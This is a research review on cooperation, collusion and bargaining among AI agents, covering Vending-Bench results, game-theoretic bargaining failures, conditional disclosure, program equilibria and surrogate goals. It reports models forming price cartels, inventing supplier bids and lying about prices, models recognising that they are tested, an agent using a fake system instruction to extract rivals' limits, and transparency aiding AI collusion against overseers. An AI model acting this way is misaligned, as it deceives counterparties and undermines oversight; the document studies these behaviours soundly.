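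According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors, so Anderson's claim that the behaviour then disappeared is too strong. Andon Labs no longer found deception or attempts to gain power over rivals. The model also earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models and lost to GPT-5.5. One would expect lower earnings if the missing training had also helped Claude stand up to hostile suppliers and competitors.

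Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to the old tactics and formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Opus 5 then made up supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the next round of models, from September.

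| Claude model | Price cartels | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Joined some, but fewer than earlier models | None found |
| Fable 5 | The only model to propose one in its Arena games | Invented a competing offer |
| Opus 5 | Proposed or joined one in all six Arena games | Invented supplier bids |
| Opus 5.5 | Considered and rejected collusion about thirty times | Invented past prices |

Opus 5.5 is the most informative case, because it refused to collude but kept lying. In one run it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was visible to the model or its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose, so Opus 5.5 had not simply forgotten the price. Whatever made it refuse to join cartels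 did not make it honest, and a single score for "cooperativeness" would hide that difference.

Misconduct is not necessary for profit either. GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned an average of $15,515, the most of any model in Andon Labs' comparison of single-player runs. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers.

These results are better evidence that leading models can form cartels than of how often they would do so in real businesses. Each model played only a handful of Arena games, and the rivals changed from one comparison to the next. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Andon Labs found Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the single-player version of the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. The model interpreted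 a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. An agent that suspects a test may be cautious or ruthless for reasons that would not apply in a real shop.

### From individual traits to group results

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli proposes that researchers stop judging agents mainly by whether they cooperate in a simulated dilemma. The classic games appear in models' training data, models' choices change with the wording, and models may behave differently if they detect that they are being evaluated. An agent might also cooperate only because it is too weak at strategy to recognise that defecting would benefit it, and it could start defecting once its strategic ability improved.

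She proposes instead that researchers first establish how a single trait affects what happens in a group, and then measure how much of that trait a given agent has. One study she cites took the first step with the habit of asking "What if everybody did that?", which led agents to use a shared resource more sustainably. If that effect held in many settings, a tester could check a new model for the habit with dozens of small tasks, without building a society of agents each time. Small tasks are also easier to disguise as ordinary work.

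The proposal lists 27 traits, among them altruism, spite, trustworthiness, persuasiveness and exploitability. Tilli leaves open which are desirable, because that depends on an agent's other traits and on where it is deployed. For example, trustworthiness makes an agent a better trading partner, but it also makes it a more reliable member of a cartel.

This is a research plan rather than a result, and it has two weak points. First, traits may combine in ways that testing them one at a time would miss. Vaid found that GPT-4.1 cheated less than a newer model when alone but more after seeing a successful cheat, so the same agent can look better or worse depending on the agents around it. Second, as Tilli admits, a badly defined trait could make earlier work obsolete. She would keep full simulations as a check on predictions.

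Part of her case against simulations is also out of date. She argues that current agents are not very strategic, but Sol's bait-and-switch over the price of drinks was strategic by any ordinary standard. Cooperation and defection in a simulation are therefore more meaningful than they used to be, although the problem of models recognising the test remains.

Other researchers vary the rules instead of the agents. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde introduces CoopEval, a framework for comparing mechanisms meant to keep agents cooperating in social dilemmas. He also describes early work suggesting that agents may cooperate more when they get a signal that they are similar. Researchers need both approaches, because a rule that works for one kind of agent may fail for another. Both approaches also risk enabling collusion. For example, a signal that helps similar agents trust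 each other could help two sellers running on the same model keep prices high.

### Skills that serve both cooperation and harm

Research on cooperation may also make agents more dangerous, because the abilities to understand others and make commitments are also useful for deception and threats. When Opus 5.5 chose a false price that a supplier would accept, it needed the same insight into the supplier that an honest agent needs to find a fair price. Persuasion, the skill that distinguished the best agents in the Concordia contest, is useful for fraud too.

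The Cooperative AI Foundation accepts the objection and responds by calling for differential progress, which means advancing skills that raise social welfare "in a wide range of environments" faster than skills that are equally useful for deceiving or disempowering others. A project can meet this standard even if some of its results would help a deceiver, as long as the project helps beneficial uses more.

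The standard is sensible but hard to apply. Suppose a tester compares agents with and without a certain skill in ten environments. The skill raises total welfare by 10 in eight of them and lowers it by 50 in the other two. It helps in most environments, but its net effect is 80 − 100 = −20. The result depends on which environments the tester includes, how common each will be in the world, and how the tester weighs a seller's gain against a buyer's loss.

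It is hard to think of a skill that helps agents cooperate without also helping them collude. An agent that looks for changes that benefit everyone involved may help form a cartel, since a cartel benefits every seller in it. Spotting lies protects honest agents from exploitation, but it also makes cartels more stable, because a member can only punish undercutting that it detects.

No one has yet shown that developers can reliably advance the good uses of such skills without also advancing the bad ones. In 2025 the Foundation itself listed how far this is possible as a research question. Until that question is answered, calling a project "differential progress" describes the funder's aim but doesn't establish that the project is safe.

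Propensities look like a better target than capabilities. Opus 5.5 knew how a cartel would work, since it considered joining one about thirty times, but it still declined. A developer could leave the skill in place and train the agent in when to use it. Studying propensities also fits the Foundation's test of whether work would happen anyway. Companies will make agents more persuasive and better at reading others because customers will pay for it, so a charity adds little by helping. Fewer companies will pay to find out why an agent turns down a profitable cartel.

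### What is neglected

Detecting cartels in a simulated shop is no longer neglected. Andon Labs tests new models from several companies and publishes what it finds, and Anthropic has changed its training in response to such behaviour. Another grant for a similar simulated market would probably add little.

Researchers have given much less attention to what makes agents inclined to cooperate or not. The best-known causal claim is Anthropic's explanation of Claude's conduct in the Arena, which rests largely on a comparison between successive models. But Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in many ways, and Anthropic also reported that it showed less deception and less cooperation with misuse in general tests. A cleaner experiment would start with copies of one open-weight model, train only some of them to resist hostile agents, keep everything else the same, and put them all in the same market.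 Academics could do this without access to a company's best models, though they would still have to test whether the result held for those models.

Researchers also know little about how long good propensities survive. The table of Claude models compares separate releases, so it can't show what happens when someone keeps training one agent. A shop might take a model that refuses to fix prices and train it further, using the shop's own profits as the reward. Researchers could replicate this training and test at regular intervals whether the model becomes less likely to refuse. The maker of the original model has some reason to care, but the shop may profit if the refusal weakens, and philanthropic money is meant to fill this kind of gap in incentives.

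Tests that separate good coordination from bad are probably the easiest of the three to build. The existing ones each cover only half the problem. Concordia rewards agents for coordinating in situations where coordination is good, and an agent in the Arena could avoid joining a cartel by refusing to talk to its rivals. A better test would use matched pairs of scenarios. In one, the agents of two delivery firms could agree to share a half-empty lorry. In the other, they could agree to divide the city between them to avoid competing. Both deals would raise the firms' profits by the same amount, but only the second would raise customers' prices. A good agent would accept the first deal and refuse the second, and an agent that accepted or refused both would fail.

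A small team could write a hundred such pairs in a few months at most, and AI could draft many of them. Choosing the right answers would take more care. It is easy to approve of sharing a lorry and to condemn dividing up a city, but an agent will also face cases like the strike, on which lawyers and economists may disagree.

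## Bargaining when each side has private information

Two agents can fail to reach a deal that both of their principals would have liked, even if neither agent makes a mistake. The usual cause is private information, which is something one party knows and the other does not. Suppose a seller would accept $100 or more for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $140. Neither agent knows the other side's limit, and each has a reason to hide its own. If the buyer's agent admits to $140, the buyer will probably end up paying close to that. So the buyer's agent offers less than its limit, the seller's agent asks for more than its own, and sometimes they fail to agree on a price.

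Bluffing like this is rational. A lower offer brings a better price if the deal goes through, but makes the deal less likely. An agent that wants the best average result for its principal will accept some risk of losing the deal.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules can completely remove this problem. Their theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one item. Each side knows its own value for the item, but knows only the range of values that the other might have and how likely each one is. The two values are independent, every value within a range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can tell in advance whether a trade makes sense. Each side cares only about its average gain. Under these conditions, no rules can meet all of the following requirements:

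- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Neither side can gain by misreporting its value.
- Each side, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by walking away.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

The standard example shows how much is lost. Let the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side writes down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between. In the best-known equilibrium, each side's price rises in a straight line with its value:

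buyer's offer = ⅔v + 1/12

seller's ask = ⅔c + 1/4

A buyer who offers slightly more makes a few extra deals but pays slightly more in every deal that would have gone through anyway. The two effects balance at the offer given by the formula. The seller faces the same trade-off when lowering the asking price.

The offer reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, which happens with probability (3/4)² ÷ 2 = 9/32, or about 28%. If the two sides traded whenever v was higher than c, they would trade half the time, so 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. The expected surplus, meaning the average gain from trade with failed deals counted as zero, falls from 1/6 to 9/64. This is a loss of only about 16%, because the deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain.

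In the bicycle example, 1 stands for $200. A buyer with a limit of $140 offers $110 and a seller with a limit of $100 asks for about $117, so they miss a deal that would have gained them $40 in total. If the buyer's limit were $150, the buyer would offer just enough for the deal to go through.

No other rules do better on average in this example without outside money. A subsidy would make honesty easy to arrange. The buyer would pay the cost the seller reports, and the seller would receive the value the buyer reports. Neither side's report would affect its own price, so neither would gain by lying. For the bicycle, the buyer would pay $100 and the seller would receive $140, so someone else would have to supply the other $40. On average, the subsidy would equal the entire gain from trade.

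The theorem doesn't cover cases where everyone knows in advance that a trade would benefit both sides. If everyone knows that the seller will take $110 and that the buyer will pay at least $120, a fixed price of $115 always works. The theorem also assumes that people can state how much the item is worth to them but can't prove it, and AI agents might be able to prove it.

### War as a failed bargain

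The same gamble can lead to war. Fearon gave private information as one of three explanations for why rational states fight.

Two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost the first country 10. It would cost the second either 5 or 30, with equal probability, and only the second country knows which. The first country makes one offer, and the second either accepts it or goes to war. War is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to the first country. It is worth 45 to the second country if fighting costs it 5, and 20 if fighting costs it 30. The table shows what the first country gets from each offer.

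| Offer to the second country | If its cost is 30 | If its cost is 5 | First country's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | It accepts: 80 | It fights: 40 | 60 |
| 45 | It accepts: 55 | It accepts: 55 | 55 |

Offering 20 is better for the first country on average, although it leads to war half the time. If they fight, the two countries end up with a total of 40 + 45 = 85 instead of 100. A split that gave the second country 50 would have left both better off. The second country can't prevent the war by announcing that its cost is only 5, because a country with a cost of 30 would say the same to get 45 instead of 20.

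A more destructive war can make the first country more careful. If fighting did it more than 20 in damage, offering 45 would be the better choice. But if every number in the example were a million times larger, the choice would stay the same and the loss would be a million times greater.

The example also assumes that both countries agree on how likely each cost is. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where Clifton wrote the 2020 agenda, points out that even very intelligent agents may start with different beliefs about each other. More evidence may not bring those beliefs together, because each agent has a reason to hide the facts that would resolve the disagreement. The group has proposed that agents agree on an explicit model of their situation, including the probabilities they assign to each other's private information, before bargaining.

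### What AI agents could do differently

AI agents might be able to prove facts about themselves, let others inspect their code, or run simulations of one another. Simulation helps with some kinds of uncertainty. Clifton suggests, for example, that a simulator both countries trust could supply the odds for the lottery that could replace a war. But in the example above, the countries already agree on the odds. One of them doesn't know how much the other would suffer in a war, and a simulation can't supply that information unless the other country reveals it.

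Proof would solve the problem in the example. If the second country can prove its cost is 5, it gets an offer of 45. The first country can then take silence as a sign that the cost is 30 and offer 20, so the two countries don't fight in either case. Economists call this unraveling. The party with the most favourable facts reveals them, which makes silence look worse, so the party with the next most favourable facts reveals them too, and so on until everything is known.

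Unraveling fails if the proof also exposes something that the other side can exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country whose army has a weak point in one of two places. Its opponent would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it doesn't guess. Inspectors measuring the army's strength would also find the weak point. A strong country therefore refuses the inspection, and if its opponent thinks it is probably weak, they go to war. With the numbers above, proof would bring the second country an offer of about 45, which is no more than it expects from fighting. Even a small loss from an exposed weak point would make it better off refusing the inspection.

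DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure. Each party hands its decisions to a program that can read the other party's program. Each program reveals its owner's secret only if the other will do the same and then follow an agreed plan, such as a peaceful split with no sneak attack. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and responds in the way that most limits the other party's gains. The method requires binding promises as well as proof, since the plan has to hold after the secrets are revealed.

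They prove that such programs can support a very wide range of equilibrium outcomes, including ones in which the parties waste nothing. An outcome qualifies if it is feasible and each party, knowing only its own private information, expects to do at least as well as it could while being punished. When the parties can prove what they say, the rules don't have to make honesty profitable, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem is no longer an obstacle.

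The bicycle agents could use programs that reveal both limits and then set the price halfway between them. With limits of $100 and $140, the price would be $120. In the uniform example, the agents would then make every worthwhile deal, and the expected surplus would rise from 9/64 back to 1/6. The buyer's agent should prove its $140 limit only after the two sides have agreed on the pricing rule, because otherwise the seller's agent could demand $139.

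Making the programs work takes some care. If each reveals its secret only after checking that the other will, they can go on checking each other forever. One solution is to cooperate only with an exact copy of oneself, but then two programs that behave identically and differ in a single line of code would treat each other as enemies. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead have each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, which ends the loop. Shared random numbers make all the programs do this at the same moment. The price is that a cheater can gain a little, but no more than

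u × (1 ÷ (1 − ε)² − 1)

where u is the largest payoff that anyone can get in the game. If u is 100 and ε is 1%, cheating brings at most about 2.

### Why disclosure may not work in practice

DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an ideal, and they wrote in 2023 that no AI system or human institution was transparent enough to meet its assumptions. An agent would first have to show that the code it shares is the code that controls it. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices, adds that someone might change the code after inspection.

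Sharing code can also reveal the secret it is supposed to protect. If the buyer's limit is written into the agent's instructions, anyone who reads them learns the limit without having to offer anything in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private facts in a separate module. They also describe a secure box in which copies of the two agents read each other's full code and report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tries to send out a fact that the other side refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) treats transparency as a design choice, so that each program receives selected information about the other instead of its full code. That might suit companies with trade secrets, but they would have to find out how much each side needs to see to trust the other.

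Language models are harder still to inspect, because their dispositions are spread across billions of numbers rather than written as rules. Agents from different developers may be unable to understand each other's commitments unless the developers plan for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing a model's source code may be impractical and that different implementations may be incompatible. Agents that can read each other perfectly must still favor the same plan. If one program accepts only an equal split of the gain and the other accepts only the usual market price, each will conclude that the other has refused to cooperate.

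For ordinary trade, the largest gap may be between an agent's instructions and what the person who gave them would accept. A secure box could prove that a buyer's agent has instructions to pay no more than $120, but not that the buyer would refuse to pay $140. A buyer who knows that the instructions will be disclosed has the same reason to understate the limit as one who haggles in person, so deals would still fail. Conditional disclosure is more promising for facts that don't depend on anyone's state of mind, such as a company's stock levels or the strength of an army.

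### Do language models miss good deals?

A failed negotiation is avoidable only if some deal would have suited both sides, so researchers must know both sides' limits to count avoidable failures. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) assigned secret limits to buyers' and sellers' agents for real product listings and let them exchange messages and binding offers for up to ten rounds. Five models played every opponent in both roles, for a total of 15,000 negotiations, and a deal was possible in two thirds of them.

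Averaged over their opponents, the models closed between 86% and 98% of the possible deals, so between 2% and 14% failed avoidably. These figures aren't comparable with the 44% failure rate in the uniform example, because Bergemann and colleagues' agents could look up past prices and had several rounds to find each other's limits. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst as a buyer. Its deal rate fell to 80% in one group of buyers with fairly low limits and reached 90% among those with the highest. This fits the theory, in which deals with little to gain fail first. A deal rate alone therefore doesn't show how much value the agents lost.

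Some agents closed deals they should have refused. In negotiations where no price suited both sides and OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit 11.5% of the time. Training agents only to agree more often could make this worse.

Delay can also destroy value. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models play 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract in which only the buyer knew how strong demand would be. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases, but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for the theory's rational players. Under the costs of waiting they assumed, this delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible gain. Liang and Xu treat those costs as a stress test, and two agents exchanging messages may get through three rounds in seconds, so the loss would be serious only where waiting does serious harm, as in a strike or a war.

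The largest experiment can't show which breakdowns in bargaining were avoidable. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) describes a contest led by MIT in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then held 180,098 negotiations over things like the price of a chair, a flat's rental terms and a job contract. Agents with warm instructions did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points per deal. Dominant agents got more out of each deal but ended up in more impasses. The agent with the best combined results reached agreement 81% of the time, one of the highest rates in the contest, so impasses were common. But the study scored agents on value claimed, value created, speed and the other side's satisfaction, and none of these measures distinguishes an impasse in which both sides missed a beneficial deal from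 one in which no such deal existed.

The contest showed that a language model may be unable to keep its limit private. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), one successful agent sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their opening, middle and final offers, and promised that it would not see the answers. An agent that falls for this reveals its information and gets nothing in return. The deal may well go through, but at a bad price for the agent's principal.

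### Who gets the better price

Most of this research provides more evidence on how agents divide the gains than on whether they lose them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees for a week without asking the employees to approve anything. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. In two of the three comparison versions, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5.

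For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the deals the two models made for them as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

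People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Some of those may have been good deals that Haiku would have missed, but Opus may also have won items that people represented by Haiku wanted. Anthropic doesn't report how many worthwhile deals the agents missed. The market was unusually friendly, since the buyers and sellers were colleagues and Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend.

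Stronger models also claimed more of the available gain in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment. As a seller, o3 got 77% on average, while DeepSeek-V3 got 50%. Liang and Xu found that a model's maker can matter more than its strength. When models played copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's.

### Will better negotiators fail more often?

The 2026 experiments give some reason to expect bargaining to break down less often as models improve. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 took the largest share of the gain and had the highest deal rates. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, then conceded enough to close the deal. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest models took more rounds than the weakest but, before counting losses from delay, captured 98.9% of the possible gain, compared with 91.0% for the weakest.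 The models in Bergemann and colleagues' test date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

But theory predicts that some breakdown will remain however capable the agents are, because an agent can gain on average by risking it. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which revise their estimates by the rules of probability, in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals that the others often rejected. The first country in the war example takes the same risk when it offers 20. Language models may reach so many deals partly because they don't yet bargain as selfishly as the theory's rational players.

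Training can make agents more or less likely to reach a deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which an agent trained by trial and error failed to reach a deal with people more often than an agent trained to imitate people did. Bergemann and colleagues got the opposite result. They first trained small open models on examples of another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but lowered their deal rates. Trial-and-error training against GPT-4.1 then brought the deal rates back up but reduced the share. They attribute this to the reward, which didn't teach the models to distinguish walking away sensibly from accepting a bad deal. How often future agents miss good deals will therefore depend partly on what their developers reward.

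### Which parts of the problem are neglected

Businesses already pay for better negotiation. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI agents to handle supplier deals, and Liang and Xu list several companies that sell such agents to large buyers. These customers want good prices and lose money when an agent walks away from a useful supplier, so the market will reduce failures caused by incompetence.

The market won't remove bargaining failures that result from a strategy that benefits one side. In the war example, offering 20 instead of 45 raises the first country's average result by 5 and lowers the second country's by 12.5, so the two together lose 7.5. A company that sold bargaining agents to the first country would recommend offering 20, and the country would be right to buy. In ordinary trade this kind of loss is usually small, because the failed deals would have produced little gain and both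 people can look for someone else to trade with. It becomes a serious safety problem when the stakes are high and neither side can deal with someone else instead.

None of the experiments with hidden limits tests that case. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, for example, agents that fail to agree keep what they had. The Center on Long-Term Risk argued soon after the 2020 agendas that very little work addressed catastrophic conflict between AI systems that each serve their own principals faithfully. The Center does such research itself and was inviting applications for funding at the time, so it was not neutral. But the studies published since then mostly measure prices and deal rates, which supports its view.

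One objection to doing this work now is that future AI systems will be much better at solving bargaining problems than today's researchers. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts part of this objection but argues that the first capable systems may have to bargain with one another over what to build next, possibly in a fast-moving contest with little time for research. This is a reason to study the problem in advance, though theory developed now may not fit those systems.

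Measuring the problem looks tractable and cheap. A team could add a breakdown in bargaining that harms both sides to an existing simulator, tell one agent how likely its rival is to be tough, and see what it offers. The example above gives an exact benchmark, since a purely self-interested country should offer 20 until the chance that its rival has a cost of 5 exceeds 62.5%. Researchers could then test whether training on a company's profits makes agents gamble more, and whether a warning about the mutual harm makes them gamble less. But in this form, the experiment would be the kind of toy game that the 2026 joint call excludes.

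Building conditional disclosure is harder. The theory exists for ideal programs, but DiGiovanni and Clifton left open how to implement it with neural networks. ARIA's programme already covers some of the necessary work on secure negotiation and verification. Much less money seems to go to working out which agreement the agents should aim for once they can trust each other's disclosures. Rival developers would have to agree on compatible rules for dividing a gain, and a company whose agents currently gain more than the other side in most deals has little reason to do so.

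## Commitments, threats and ways to limit the damage

A deal can fail because one side can't show that it will keep its word, even when neither side has a secret. Suppose a company's agent offers to pay next month for data that a supplier's agent delivers today. If nothing will make the company pay, the supplier should refuse, although both would gain from the sale. A credible commitment, meaning a promise that the supplier has reason to believe, would let the sale go ahead.

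An agent that can make binding promises can also make credible threats. Suppose an agent threatens to flood a rival's website with fake orders unless the rival leaves the market. If the rival refuses, attacking would cost the agent money and achieve nothing, so the rival can reasonably ignore the threat unless the agent has bound itself to attack. Courts enforce contracts, but, as Clifton notes, the law doesn't usually let people make a threat binding by agreeing to go to prison if they back down. AI agents may be able to bind themselves without a court, for example by handing a decision to a successor with fixed instructions.

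### Programs that read each other

Software can make a promise credible if the other side can read it. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 against 0 if only one defects. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program before it moves. Suppose both submit this one:

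*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Each program compares the two texts, finds them identical and cooperates, so each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program detects the difference and defects, and A gets at most 1. The same is true for B, so neither player can gain by switching programs. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. The players cooperate even though they meet only once and cannot retaliate later.

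As with conditional disclosure, exact matching fails when the code differs in trivial ways. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls equilibria that depend on exact matching "extremely fragile", because two communities with the same idea would probably write it differently.

One repair, studied in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), is a program that defects unless it finds a proof, below a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit this program, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other will too. Two copies of it cooperate if the length limit is high enough. A theorem of mathematical logic implies that both find the proof they need, even though each proof is about a program that is searching for the same proof. The mirror-image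 program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, although its rule sounds friendlier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* has since settled what happens when the two kinds of program meet, using computer-checked proofs.

Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find, so other researchers use simulation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. This resembles tit for tat, with simulations in place of earlier rounds. If the small probability is 5%, two such programs run about 19 nested simulations on average before one of them cooperates without simulating and ends the chain. With three players, each simulation starts 1.9 new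 ones on average, so the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this with shared random numbers, like those in conditional disclosure.

Language models can already read and write short programs of this kind. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could tell from the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whether each would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced the names in the code. In a second experiment, agents wrote programs to play against each other and revised them after each match. Agents told to deceive wrote misleading code, but their payoffs were only slightly higher than their opponents'.

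Today's models would probably score above 88%, but a short program is far easier to read than the network that runs an agent. For now, an agent that wants others to believe its promise would have to let a small program carry out the deal and show that it can't override that program.

### Too many ways to cooperate

Tennenholtz also proved that any outcome the players can reach can be a program equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, which a player can always secure by defecting. For example, A can always cooperate while B cooperates half the time, which gives A 1.5 on average and B 4. This is an equilibrium because if either changes its program, the other defects and the one that changed gets at most 1. B prefers this to mutual cooperation, which would give each player 3, but A doesn't. So even when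 readable programs make cooperation possible, the players still have to agree on its terms.

Separately trained agents can fail to cooperate. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk trained pairs of agents in independent runs, as rival developers would. One learning method worked well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. It often failed in a game where two people want to go to a concert together but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky.

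Transparency may also help AI systems collude against the people who oversee them. In simulations reported in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. The paper treats that cooperation as a model of such collusion.

### The race to commit first

If several agreements are possible, an agent can try to get the one it prefers by committing to reject the others. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, but if both drivers do so at the same time, they crash. Clifton credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the worry that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will rush to make such commitments before their rivals do.

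The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Suppose the resource is worth 100, a flexible agent accepts whatever a locked-in rival leaves, and both get nothing if their demands clash. In each cell A's payoff comes first:

| | B stays flexible | B locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
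| A locks in 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If A can see that B has locked in, A does best to accept 40. The danger comes from the delay between one side making a commitment and the other verifying it, when A has to guess. By locking in, A gains 10 if B is still flexible and loses 40 if B isn't, so A expects to gain as long as it thinks the chance that B has already locked in is below 20%. If each agent independently locks in 20% of the time, they clash in 4% of cases, which is a lot when a territory or a power grid is at stake.

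Agents could make their demands revocable, so that a clash cancels them, but the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an agent may fear exploitation if it does so. In the table, if B knows that A will back down after a clash, B can lock in a demand for 60 and wait.

Better monitoring might help by shortening the delay. Clifton notes that a country watching its rival closely would probably notice it building a doomsday device. But monitoring also makes commitments more useful, because a commitment only influences those who can see it. Monitoring seems most likely to help if agents can see each other's preparations before anything is final.

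Agents could also adopt a policy of never rewarding anyone who locks in first. If everyone knew about the policy, locking in first would gain an agent nothing. But the policy is itself a commitment, and if a rival locks in before learning of it, the two commitments conflict. The race to commit first is still a theoretical worry, since today's agents have few ways to bind themselves irrevocably. It could quickly become a practical one if developers build tools for binding commitments to help agents trade.

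### Making conflict less costly

Another approach is to reduce the damage when agents clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers principals who have representatives play a game for them. By default, each principal tells its representative to play as well as it can. The principals could instead agree to rule out some moves, or to have the representatives value outcomes differently than the principals do. Such a change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every principal at least as well off as under the default, however the representatives would have played.

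*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Player 2 has an extra move, conceding everything, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it, because swerving is always better. But the players can use it if they first commit to an outcome for each combination of tokens, then each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper as their token.

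| | Original game | With tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players get payoffs of 5 and 3 if player 2 concedes everything and player 1 gives back 3 of the 8. They get −2 each, on average, if they draw lots between a real crash (probability 5/12) and both swerving (7/12).

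Every payoff with tokens is half the original payoff plus 2.5. Changing all of a player's payoffs this way doesn't affect which gambles the player prefers, so both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, for example, each dares one time in six in either version. Both dare at once one time in 36 in either version, but with tokens that outcome is much less bad for them.

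The main advantage over an ordinary compromise, such as tossing a coin for who swerves, is that the players don't have to agree on who would have won. The coin toss is worth 3 to each player on average. A player who expects the other to swerve expects 5, and would therefore refuse the toss.

They have to agree on which improvement to use, and there may be many. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 350,000 games with random payoffs. Letting players pay each other made improvements substantially more common but tended to make it harder to choose one, since a payment moves money from one side to the other. Random games are a poor guide to how often real disputes would have such improvements.

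### Redirecting threats

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement aimed at threats. A principal gives its agent an extra goal that the principal doesn't care about, so that others will threaten the extra goal instead of something that matters. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a business owner, Bob, whose rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to treat the rival burning $100 as just as bad as the advertising. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and the rival carries out that threat, Bob is unharmed.

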